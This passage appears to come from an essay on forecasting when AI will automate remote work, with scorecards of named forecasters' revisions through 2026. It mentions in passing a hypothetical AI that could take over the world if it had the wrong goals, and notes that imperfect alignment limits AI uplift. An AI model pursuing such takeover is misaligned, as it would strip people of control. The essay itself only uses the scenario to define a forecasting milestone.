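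Shifting and stretching give the same median here, but the chance of the event by December 2029 is four times higher with the stretch. A government deciding whether to prepare now would care more about that difference than about the median. Widening leaves the median unchanged but makes both early and late dates more likely. Kokotajlo widened his forecast in December 2025, in addition to shifting it by one year, giving more probability both to dramatic change within a year and to a wait of decades.

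The tails can change so much because probability accumulates more slowly there than near the median. In the unadjusted forecast, the chance that the event has happened rises by about seven percentage points a year near the median, but by only about one point a year around 2045. Subtracting a few percentage points therefore delays the median by months but dates in the tail by years.

Halstead's forecast is a real example. The model gave a nearly 90% chance of AC by January 2035, but Lifland and colleagues give January 2050 as his adjusted 90% date, about 15 years later. His median probably moved by less than a year, to January 2029. If the 80/20 mixture describes his change, the model gave roughly a 60% chance of AC by that date, so its own median was only a little earlier.

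Kokotajlo narrowed his forecast in August 2026 because the three methods agreed, and he moved it one month earlier to reflect how *AI 2027* had fared so far. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes the model's figures for his coding-uplift method, which had about half the weight in his forecast. They were November 2026 for the 10% date, October 2027 for the median and May 2031 for the 90% date. His final median was a month later, but his 10% and 90% dates were 39 months apart instead of 54. Some of that difference may come from the other two methods.

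Narrowing a forecast removes probability from early dates as well as late ones, and the next big piece of evidence favored early dates. Even before any narrowing, the model's probability for the speed-up that the group inferred in November was less than 4% with Kokotajlo's inputs.

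## What justifies an adjustment

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead all explained why they departed from their model's results. Besiroglu told Patel the direction and size of his adjustment but not the reason for it. A reason alone doesn't justify an adjustment, because the unadjusted forecast may already account for that reason, or it may justify a change of only three months when the forecaster makes one of three years.

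### Something the model leaves out

An adjustment is easiest to defend when the forecaster can name a factor the model omits, say whether it makes the date earlier or later, and estimate by how much. Lifland named two such factors and the direction of each, but did not estimate the size of their effects. He moved his date for AC later because of a data shortage, and his date for TED-AI earlier because AI could help with chips.

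The size of an adjustment should reflect how likely the factor is. If a data shortage has a 30% chance of happening and would delay AI by two years, the average delay is about seven months. A forecaster who adds the full two years is treating the shortage as certain.

Double counting is harder to avoid. If a factor was already slowing AI down while the trend was forming, the trend includes its effect. Suppose AI's poor judgement has slowed the growth of coding uplift, so that the extra speed from AI doubles every five months instead of every four. Anyone who extends the five-month trend has already allowed for poor judgement. Adding another 25% to the doubling time for the same reason would count it twice, lengthening Kokotajlo's wait from 21 months to almost 27.

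In August 2026, Halstead noticed that AI's poor judgement and imperfect alignment had already reduced uplift, so he thought the trend should already reflect them. They would justify a later date only if judgement and alignment improved more slowly than technical skill, and so limited uplift more than before.

The AI Futures Model leaves out AI's help with making chips, so adjusting its forecast for that help carries less risk of double counting. It would be a weaker reason to shorten Erdil's forecast, because he has already taken it into account.

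### Unknown problems

Forecasters also adjust for problems they can't name, usually by choosing a later date. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) uses a building project to explain why plans run late. Builders finish on time only if the materials arrive, nobody goes on strike and the weather stays normal. Each failure is unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be substantial, and people intuitively underestimate it. Automating all remote work also has many requirements, including chips, electricity, investment and several abilities that AI still lacks. If ten independent requirements each had a 95% chance of being met on schedule, the chance of meeting all ten on schedule would be about 60%.

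Late surprises can also be bigger than early ones, which is why forecasts have long right tails, but they move a forecast's late dates much more than its median. If a forecast has the same chance of arrival every year, adding a 10% chance that something stops AI for good makes the average wait infinite. But the median wait grows by only 17%, from 20 years to 23.4 or from two years to two years and four months.

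The building example fits a plan better than a trend. A builder's schedule describes what happens if nothing goes wrong, whereas a trend in revenue or time horizons already includes the effects of ordinary setbacks. AI developers may also have several ways around an obstacle. If five independent approaches to long-term memory each have a 30% chance of working, there is an 83% chance that at least one will.

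Surprises have moved AI forecasts in both directions. In the evidence from the first half of 2026, Wiblin counted five developments that favoured an earlier date and one that favoured a later date. Useful AI agents, for example, arrived about a year sooner than he would have guessed. Over 2025, by contrast, many experts moved their dates later.

Unknown factors are therefore a good reason to widen a forecast's range of dates. To move the forecast later, a forecaster also needs evidence that this kind of model tends to give dates that are too early. The AI Futures Project had some, because its model's dates moved later when the group improved the model in December 2025. But the speed-up that the group inferred in November 2026 was faster than the model predicted, so the model's unnoticed mistakes don't all make its dates too early.

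### The planning fallacy

People tend to underestimate how long their projects will take, even when they remember that earlier ones ran late. Kahneman and Tversky call this the planning fallacy. Wishful thinking explains only some of it, because people often underestimate even when they face a penalty for doing so. Kahneman and Tversky think the main cause is that planners consider the details of their own project and don't ask how long such projects usually take.

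Kahneman and Tversky argue that adding a margin for delays rarely corrects the error, because the new estimate stays too close to the first one, which acts as an anchor. Besiroglu's adjustment could have the same weakness, because he started from the date Erdil had just given. If Erdil had said 2060, "five years or 20%" might have sounded just as natural.

Their alternative starts from similar cases and has five steps:

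1. Choose a reference class, a group of similar cases whose outcomes are known or easy to estimate.
2. Estimate the average outcome in the class and how widely outcomes vary.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, using everything particular to it.
4. Estimate how well such predictions match outcomes, as a correlation *ρ* between 0 (no better than chance) and 1 (perfect).
5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average:

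corrected estimate = class average + *ρ* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books sell 4,000 on average. The publisher thinks they could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so Kahneman and Tversky convert the 80% into a rough correlation of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

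If the publisher could not predict sales at all, *ρ* would be 0 and the best estimate for every book would be 4,000. Unlike a margin chosen by feel, the procedure determines the size of the adjustment as well as its direction. Kahneman and Tversky suggested the procedure but had not tested it systematically.

### Which cases resemble AI?

The choice of reference class, which the procedure requires, can affect an AI forecast more than anything else in the calculation. The table starts from an intuitive forecast that AI will automate all remote work in two years. The class averages are illustrative except for 200 years, which is how long Erdil, before he knew much about AI, would have expected economic growth to take to reach 30% a year.

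| Average wait in the class | Corrected wait if *ρ* = 0.3 | *ρ* = 0.6 | *ρ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 2.1 years |
| 20 years | 14.6 years | 9.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 200 years | 141 years | 81 years | 22 years |

Barnett told Erdil that he had held a similar view early on but had put the date in the late 21st century. Their starting estimates were therefore more than a hundred years apart, even though both men began with a general view of history.

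It makes more sense to apply the correction to the logarithm of the wait than to the wait in years, because waits for new technologies differ by large factors. With a class average of 200 years and *ρ* = 0.6, using the logarithm gives 12.6 years instead of 81.

Kahneman and Tversky accept that some questions, such as when leukaemia will be cured, have almost no useful reference class. The question of when AI will automate all remote work looks like another. In these cases, they suggest comparing a different quantity. Two inventions may have nothing in common, but a forecaster can still compare the percentages by which their developers went over budget. For AI, a forecaster could measure how far earlier forecasts of AI milestones missed, as a percentage of the predicted wait. Those forecasts cover the same technology, and some come from the same forecasters, though none of the milestones is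 as large a change as the automation of all remote work.

Other reference classes suit only parts of the question. The dot-com boom is a precedent for revenue growth but not for what AI can learn to do. Large engineering projects are a good reference class for an AI company's prediction about its next system, because the company is planning its own work. They fit METR's trend in time horizons less well, because that trend is already based on past outcomes.

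Nobody has a good estimate of *ρ* for long-range AI forecasts either. Memory is a poor guide because people overestimate how predictable past events were and recall the striking cases. Besiroglu remembered a senior researcher, now at Anthropic, who told people in 2017 not to start a PhD because AI would automate everyone before they finished. That forecast was wrong, but we can't estimate how often such forecasts fail from one case.

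### Adjustments in business

Researchers have studied judgemental adjustments far more thoroughly in business than in AI. Companies often use software to predict sales of each product and then let staff change the result. The review *Forecasting* (2020) calls this the most common way to use judgement in practical forecasting.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared more than 60,000 forecasts with outcomes at four companies. At three of the companies, adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often made forecasts less accurate. Staff who raised a sales forecast were much less likely to improve it than staff who lowered one, and they moved it in the wrong direction more often.

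*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an earlier article about the same companies, shows how much of the benefit bad adjustments destroyed. On average the companies adjusted 75% of their forecasts, and the food manufacturer adjusted 91%. Excluding the retailer, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Over a third of the upward adjustments were in the wrong direction. If these companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points.

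Fildes and Goodwin think large adjustments did better because staff, who risk embarrassment if a large adjustment goes wrong, tend to make one only when they know something important, such as an upcoming sales promotion. Making a small adjustment larger would not make it more accurate, because the benefit of large adjustments comes from the information behind them.

The retailer's upward changes raised the average error from 32% to 65%, but its staff were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, and calling the result a forecast. AI forecasters can make the same mistake by moving a median earlier as a precaution. A government that wants to be ready in time may reasonably plan for a date by which AI has only a 10% chance of automating all remote work, but the median is the date by which that chance reaches 50%.

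*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Staff adjustments to software forecasts typically improved them for only just over half of the products. The paper found little evidence that staff made good use of information the software lacked, and they seemed to react to irrelevant cues instead.

Judgement helps in some settings. In a large field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* found that letting staff override the forecasts raised profits by 4.92% on average. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews older field studies, including one in which only product knowledge made planners' forecasts significantly more accurate. In another, managers at a British healthcare company were good at spotting which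 statistical forecasts were wrong, but they also made changes to please colleagues who wanted smoother-looking forecasts.

These results apply only partly to AI timelines. Sales staff forecast the same products repeatedly, so they can learn which adjustments worked. Kahneman and Tversky report that weather forecasters gave accurate ranges for the next day's temperature, and attribute this to repetition and quick feedback. Full automation of remote work will happen at most once, and a forecaster who expects it in 2045 may wait decades to learn whether an adjustment helped.

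The finding about the direction of adjustments doesn't transfer to AI forecasts. Raising a sales forecast is optimistic for everyone in the company, but an early date for AI is good news to an investor and bad news to someone who fears the technology. Sales software also extends a long record of past sales, while the AI Futures Model depends heavily on guesses, so forecasters may have more errors to correct by judgement.

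The finding about information should transfer best, because it doesn't depend on the product. Fildes and Goodwin advise forecasters to record an explicit reason for every adjustment. In their survey, 69% of companies claimed to do this, but none of the four companies they observed did it effectively.

### Other people's forecasts

Moving towards another person's forecast makes sense when that person has evidence or skills the forecaster lacks. An Anthropic employee has seen internal models that outsiders haven't, and an economist may know more about how quickly companies reorganise their work. Adjusting helps less when both people have studied the same data. Erdil and Besiroglu ran Epoch AI together, so a reader who treats their forecasts of 2045 and 2040 as independent counts much of the same evidence twice.

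Agreement among experts can persuade people more than it should. Kahneman and Tversky suspect that the public would trust a conclusion more if all three experts on a panel supported it than if ten out of twelve did. They find this hard to justify because the larger panel provides more evidence.

Double counting gets worse when people defer to each other one after another. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara privately expect AI to automate all remote work in 2, 10 and 12 years. Ann publishes her 2 years. Ben averages her forecast with his own and publishes 6. Cara averages both published forecasts with her own 12 and gets 6.7 years, although the average of the three private views is 8. Ann's opinion has half the weight in Cara's forecast, because Cara counted it once directly and once through Ben's forecast.

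One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Broad Timelines* tries to prevent such "deference cascades" by publishing probabilities close to those they held before deferring to anyone. Deferring makes this person's forecast slightly wider, with a later median but also a higher chance of a very early date. Publishing both versions would be better, because readers could combine the forecasts people made before deferring and use the adjusted ones for decisions. Kokotajlo came close to doing this when he explained why he had lengthened his doubling time.

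### "Update all the way"

Barnett raised a different reason to adjust in his podcast with Erdil. If all of Erdil's recent revisions had shortened his timelines, Erdil could expect the next one to shorten them too. Barnett asked why Erdil shouldn't "update all the way" now and adopt Barnett's own dates, or even Kokotajlo's.

The principle behind the question is sound. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after seeing new evidence. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance of full automation by 2035 and thinks there is a 60% chance that next year's evidence will raise it to 40%. The other 40% of the time, the evidence must lower it to 15%:

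0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 15% = 30%

If they instead expect it to stay at 30% in those cases, the average is 36%, so they should already be forecasting 36%. The rule applies to the average revision, so a forecaster can expect many small changes in one direction as long as a rarer, larger change in the other direction balances them.

Median dates also move later simply because time passes. On the simple curve through Erdil's figures, the median is still 20 years away after a year in which nothing happens and nobody learns anything, so the median date becomes one year later. Repeated moves to earlier dates are therefore a little more surprising than they look.

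Erdil replied that he hadn't revised his view often enough to show a bias. Erdil and Barnett discuss how his forecast for AI that could do any remote job fell from about 40 years in November 2023 to about 30. The old figure of 200 years was for economic growth, and the 20 years in his essay may not be a separate revision. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would all shorten the forecast, as in Barnett's pattern, one time in eight, and two would do so one time in four. Those chances are too high for the pattern to establish a bias, so Erdil is right on this narrow point.

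Erdil's explanation of what went wrong is better evidence than the count. He had expected the leading AI companies' revenue growth to slow more than it did as they got bigger. In 2023 he guessed that they might earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year in ten years' time. By the time of the podcast, he thought $100 billion was plausible five or six years after that guess. His forecast of 2045 again assumes a slowdown, so it could repeat the mistake. Revenue figures come out every quarter, so he can check this assumption far more often than he revises his median.

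The revenue error also suggests how large the adjustment should be. If everything in his 2023 forecast took 55% as long as he had expected, 40 years would become 22. That is close to the 20 years in his essay but still well short of Barnett's position. Knowing the direction of an adjustment is not enough to justify moving all the way to another forecaster's date.

Forecasters have also revised in both directions. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Toby Ord points out that since 2023 Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later while Erdil's had moved earlier. Kokotajlo's then moved earlier again. The average forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, fell from about 50 years away to about five over a five-year period. If that trend had continued, the forecast date would soon have been in the past. Wiblin's experience shows the risk of following the latest trend in opinion.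 He made a video explaining why experts' timelines had grown longer, but they were already getting shorter by the time he published it.

### The case for broad timelines

Ord, the philosopher who questioned whether AI progress was getting more expensive, thinks most people should hold a broad forecast that gives serious weight to both short and long timelines, rather than debate which is right. Well-informed people have looked at the evidence for years and still disagree, so anyone with a narrow forecast must think the others are very unlikely to be right. Many of those experts have broad forecasts themselves. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's 80% range for AI that matches top experts ran from 2027 to after 2050.

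Ord's own median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. His 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. In an August 2026 interview with Wiblin, he repeated the 2038 median but said he couldn't rule out such AI within nine months.

Research on overconfidence supports him. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains the right answer, the answer should fall outside it 2% of the time, but Kahneman and Tversky report that it typically does so more than 25% of the time. Telling people to widen their ranges helps little, because they can't know how much wider to make them.

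Kahneman and Tversky's formula gives one answer. If outcomes in the reference class have a range of width *c*, the range for a single case should be

*c* × √(1 − *ρ*²)

With *ρ* = 0.6, as in the publishing example, the range is still 80% as wide as the range for the whole class, so even a fairly good forecaster should be nearly as uncertain as someone who knows only the class.

A participant in the forum discussion accepts Ord's main claim but gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research in under two and a half years, and a 50% chance that it will in under five. Deferring to other experts barely changes these figures, because the participant finds the arguments for short timelines good even though those arguments haven't produced a consensus. This is a serious challenge to Ord's first argument, because experts deserve equal weight only if they have considered the same evidence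 equally well, and a long disagreement can persist because some of them haven't. For example, someone who has studied METR's November report has a reason to give less weight to a forecast made before it came out.

This doesn't justify a narrow forecast, though, and the participant's own forecast isn't narrow. If the chance of arrival stayed the same every year, a 50% chance within five years would mean a 25% chance that it takes more than ten. The participant and Ord disagree more about what to do. The participant thinks most people should prepare for early dates, since early arrival would be riskier and the preparation would still be useful if AI came later. Ord wants some people to start projects that take many years to produce results, such as new research fields.

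Another participant objects that Ord's milestone is vague, and that people may argue for years about whether AI has reached it. That could be part of why his forecast is so broad. Ord replies that a precise milestone, such as AI replacing 99% of remote jobs, would only shift the uncertainty, because he would then have to forecast how that milestone relates to the dangers he cares about.

### A test for an adjustment

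A reader can judge an adjustment if the forecaster states the raw forecast, the reason for changing it, the size of the change, the evidence for that size, and a result that would lead the forecaster to drop the adjustment. The table applies these five criteria to Besiroglu's shading and to Lifland's forecast for AC in January 2026.

| | Besiroglu | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Raw forecast | Erdil's 2045 | Model's median of late 2030 |
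| Reason | None given | Mainly unnoticed mistakes in the model and a possible data shortage |
| Size | Five years or 20% earlier | About a year and a half later |
| Evidence for the size | None given | Experience with the previous model, less some credit for better testing |
| What would remove it | None given | More testing would shrink it |

Besiroglu was answering a quick question in conversation, so he may have had reasons he didn't give. One that would fit his other views is that AI lacks fewer abilities than Erdil thinks. The two had counted roughly one major new ability every three years, so a difference of one or two abilities would account for the five years. A higher chance of a software-only intelligence explosion would also bring the date forward. If such an explosion before 2035 always led to full automation by 2040, Besiroglu would have to raise Erdil's 10% chance of one to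 about 24% to move the median five years earlier. But he probably didn't have this in mind, because he told Patel that the intelligence explosion was not a very useful concept and compared it to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion".

He named results that would bring his date forward, such as an AI finishing an unfamiliar game. Those results would probably bring Erdil's date forward too, so they wouldn't show whether his date should still be five years earlier than Erdil's.

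Lifland's adjustment is much better justified, but its size is still mostly a judgement. It lengthened the median wait by about 30%. If a forecast gives AC the same chance of arriving every year, adding a 16% chance that it never arrives has the same effect. Someone who thinks 16% is too high has a reason to make a smaller adjustment.

The data shortage is easier to test than the unnoticed mistakes. Lifland expects it to matter most where companies can't rely fully on AI-generated training data. If AI systems trained mainly on AI-generated data kept improving as fast as the model predicts, including at work that nobody can check automatically, he could drop the part of his adjustment for the data shortage and keep the rest.

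## How the forecasts have fared so far

Nobody can yet score a forecast that AI will automate all remote work by 2027 or 2045. But the same forecasters have predicted test scores, time horizons and revenue, and many of those results are now known. Most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. This is evidence against the slowest forecasts of what AI can do, but weaker evidence about when it will automate remote work, because test scores may be a poor guide to automation.

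### A survey about 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
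| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were good overall, though partly by luck on FrontierMath. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% while people were still submitting forecasts. The median forecast before o3 was about 30% below the final result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it, so the errors largely cancelled out.

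The revenue forecasts were much further off. AI Digest had given respondents an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. The three companies' revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, so the doubling or tripling that many respondents expected would have brought it to $19 billion at most. It grew 4.8-fold. Even people with short timelines underestimated revenue, which is Erdil's preferred measure.

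Over a third of respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the result. For every question except revenue, 70–87% of the ranges contained it, which is close to 80% and much better than in the experiments on overconfidence that Kahneman and Tversky describe. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained the result.

People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 scored slightly lower on the tests than people who expected this later, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 40% of the time if the two groups were equally good. The comparison doesn't help much in judging Erdil's forecast, because 90% of respondents expected such machines by 2040, which is a short timeline by his standards.

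### Time horizons at the end of 2026

In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel how long the best 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That result already exceeded the public's median forecast and was within 25 minutes of the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

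The panel's answers look like an extension of the old trend. A horizon of 1.5 hours in late April would reach 3.4 hours by the end of December if it doubled every seven months, as horizons did from 2019 to 2025, and 6.4 hours if it doubled every four months, the rate Kokotajlo estimated that spring.

METR's November figure of 27 hours is for 50% success on a new, harder set of tasks, so it is not directly comparable. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same as GPT-5's, the figure corresponds to about 4.9 hours at 80% success, which is above all three medians. It would grow to about 6.3 hours by the end of the year.

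The same calculation implies that the 80% horizon will reach eight hours in early 2027. The median superforecaster expected this in 2028, the median expert in 2030, and the median member of the public in 2037.

Superforecasters predicted slightly faster progress than experts did on both of these questions, but they have been less accurate than experts in the past. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions from a large 2022 tournament. Participants underestimated AI's progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and superforecasters underestimated it most. People who have forecast elections and wars accurately apparently also need some knowledge of AI to forecast its progress well.

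### Benjamin Todd's scorecard

Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, five months after publishing an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing AI companies' hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and concluded that he had been too cautious.

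| Forecast | Made by | Predicted | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% a year early |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Todd | 6 hours | On track |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $131 billion |
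| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel on both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, so most panellists' forecasts were even further off. AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of that kind by December 2027, partly because he expected a large gap between solving hard exercises with known answers and making new discoveries.

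He identifies two mistakes in his early forecasts. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the new trend and the old one, but the new trend continued. He also treated a rise from 10% to 12% on a test as equal to a rise from 2% to 4%. On many tests the score doubles at a steady rate while it is low, so a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%.

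Some forecasts were too high. He expected leading AI companies to have $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, which now looks unlikely. He and most other forecasters also expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment yet, and those cautious forecasts have been right. These two measures are closer to the automation of remote work than any test score is.

Company leaders were the only group that mostly expected too much. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in six to 18 months. But this rule could mean adding up to a year or multiplying the wait by up to three, and these give very different dates for longer forecasts. In January 2025, Amodei expected AI to surpass almost all humans at almost everything in two or three years. Adding up to a year gives 2027 to 2029, while multiplying gives 2027 to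 2034. Todd also based the rule on the same 18 months it describes, so it still needs to be tested on new predictions.

### Measuring reality against AI 2027

*AI 2027* makes many dated predictions, so it is possible to measure how far reality is behind the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. For example, leading AI companies in the scenario reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI took about six months to get there from $300 billion, roughly a third of the scenario's pace. Its revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

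Overall, they put the pace at about 65% in February 2026. They raised this to about 75% in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%.

The forecasters estimate when coding will be fully automated by dividing the time remaining in the scenario by the pace of real progress relative to it. The scenario reaches full automation of coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. By August 2026, 16 months had passed. At 75% of the scenario's pace, those 16 months covered 12 months of the scenario, leaving nine. The remaining nine would take 12 months at the same pace, so full automation of coding would arrive in August 2027.

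| Pace | Automated Coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | Late 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | End of 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |

The method is simple and uses real outcomes, but it assumes the pace will stay the same. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computation and research staff to grow more slowly. When they allowed for this in February, both dates in the 65% row moved later, to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

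The pace also depends on how the forecasters average the results. In February, averaging by category gave 58–66%, while the median of the individual predictions was 84%. A pace of 58% puts AC in April 2028, and a pace of 84% puts it 11 months earlier, in May 2027.

The measured pace also depends on which predictions are graded. The August grading left out some older ones, including mid-2025 test scores. For one of those tests, SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted 85% and the best model scored 74.5%. Some of the rise in the pace may therefore come from dropping slow measures. But the group kept its worst prediction, a measure of public concern about AI. In the discussion of the August post, Kokotajlo accepted that they perhaps should have left it out, because AI does not improve faster when more people worry about it. Leaving it out would have given earlier dates.

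In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was far behind the scenario, partly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, they calculated that this contribution was five months ahead. That put it at about April 2027 in the scenario, whereas progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would have reached only about June 2026. AI's contribution is hard to measure from outside the companies, and such a large change in three months suggests that at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

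### How Erdil's forecast has moved

Erdil's forecast for AI able to do any remote job fell from about 40 years in November 2023 to 30 and then, in his April 2025 essay, to about 20. He told Barnett that, besides his error about revenue, he had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. He had thought a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad might take twice as long as it did. He considered the revenue error more informative, and it has since grown, with Anthropic's revenue run rate of $81 billion already close to the higher of the two figures he had guessed for 2033.

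Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has since changed his forecast again. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, an episode with Erdil and Kokotajlo published on 27 November, gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040. His date has moved from about 2063 to 2040 in three years. Patel does not specify whether "full automation" includes physical work. If it does, Erdil's date for remote work alone is probably earlier.

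His view of the software-only intelligence explosion has changed more than his median. In April 2025 he gave it a 10% chance within ten years, or about 1% a year. He now gives it 10–20% within three years, or roughly 4–7% a year. The definitions differ slightly, but not enough to explain the increase. If the new rate lasted a decade, the ten-year chance would be 30–50%, enough to bring his median to around 2035. A median of 2040 makes sense if he expects the yearly chance to fall later, perhaps because companies can't keep adding chips as quickly, or if he doubts that such an explosion would lead straight to full automation.

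Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel puts Erdil's figure for the same event at around 20%, and reports that both men thought the difference was not huge. The simple curve through Erdil's April 2025 figures gave only a 12% chance that all remote work would be automated before 2029.

Erdil also made testable predictions for 2027. He expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online games shop, and to control robots doing simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. In 2025 Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if AI could finish a new, unfamiliar game. Erdil now expects something close to that within about a year and still gives a median of 2040, so he will have little reason to move his date again if it happens.

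Most of the people in FutureSearch's tracker of published forecasts moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. FutureSearch names Besiroglu as an exception, and its tracker shows him moving his date later at first.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland have changed direction. Their medians are for slightly different milestones, which the table names.

| Stated | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
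|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2030 (superhuman coder) |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 (AC) | Early 2032 (AC) |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 (AC) | Mid-2030 (AC) |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (AC) | January 2030 (AC) |
| November 2026 | Likely in 2027 (SAR) | Likely in 2027 (SAR) |

Kokotajlo had already moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 while he was working on *AI 2027*, according to Astral Codex Ten. Lifland pushed his forecast back in July 2025, after the group corrected its model and new evidence suggested that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. He pushed it back again in November, when he saw early results from the new model.

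In April 2026, both moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. AI Futures Project also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that AI would soon automate their work. Todd's scorecard suggests that those researchers' predictions may have deserved more weight.

The November revision was the largest for Lifland. Kokotajlo moved less, because in August he had already given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

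At the beginning of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. That August, he lowered this to about 15% in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had thought models might have a 50% time horizon of eight hours by then, and progress had been fast but without large jumps. In spring 2026, he raised his forecast to about 26%. His headline figure of just under 30% was for a slightly easier milestone, at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020.

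In August 2025 he expected horizons to double about every 170 days, which would bring the 50% horizon to two weeks around the start of 2028. At the rate METR now measures, it would reach two weeks in about May 2027. His forecasts are also noisy. Redwood Research quotes him as calling his guesses unstable, and he moved them noticeably later in a single week just by thinking about them. A change of a few percentage points may therefore reflect no new evidence.

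Other forecasters changed their forecasts at the same times. FutureSearch found that Todd was the only person it tracks who moved his forecast earlier during 2025, and that everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved theirs earlier. They were all watching the same models, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than if a dozen people had reached the same view separately. Patel (2026) described a similar change in November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but after three months of rethinking he expected it by 2030.

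### Which adjustments helped?

Few adjustments can be checked against an outcome yet, but one described in Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) can. In January 2026, she extended METR's long-run trend to the end of the year and got a 50% horizon of a little under 20 hours. Recent progress looked faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the result would be under 40.

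By March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra thought her forecast was much too low. METR's November estimate of 27 hours is close to her forecast after all, but the tasks are now harder, so the same models might have reached a longer horizon on the old ones. Either way, she adjusted in the right direction and gave a reason specific to the trend she was extending.

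A forecaster's stated reason can also be wrong. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey lowered their forecasts for Cybench because they thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores. The result was 20 percentage points above the median forecast.

Lifland's adjustment of April 2025 is harder to judge. It moved his forecast for the superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 now looked more right and that he was glad he had lengthened the forecast. But no superhuman coder had arrived, so he was comparing the old forecast with his new one, which already included another adjustment for unknown mistakes.

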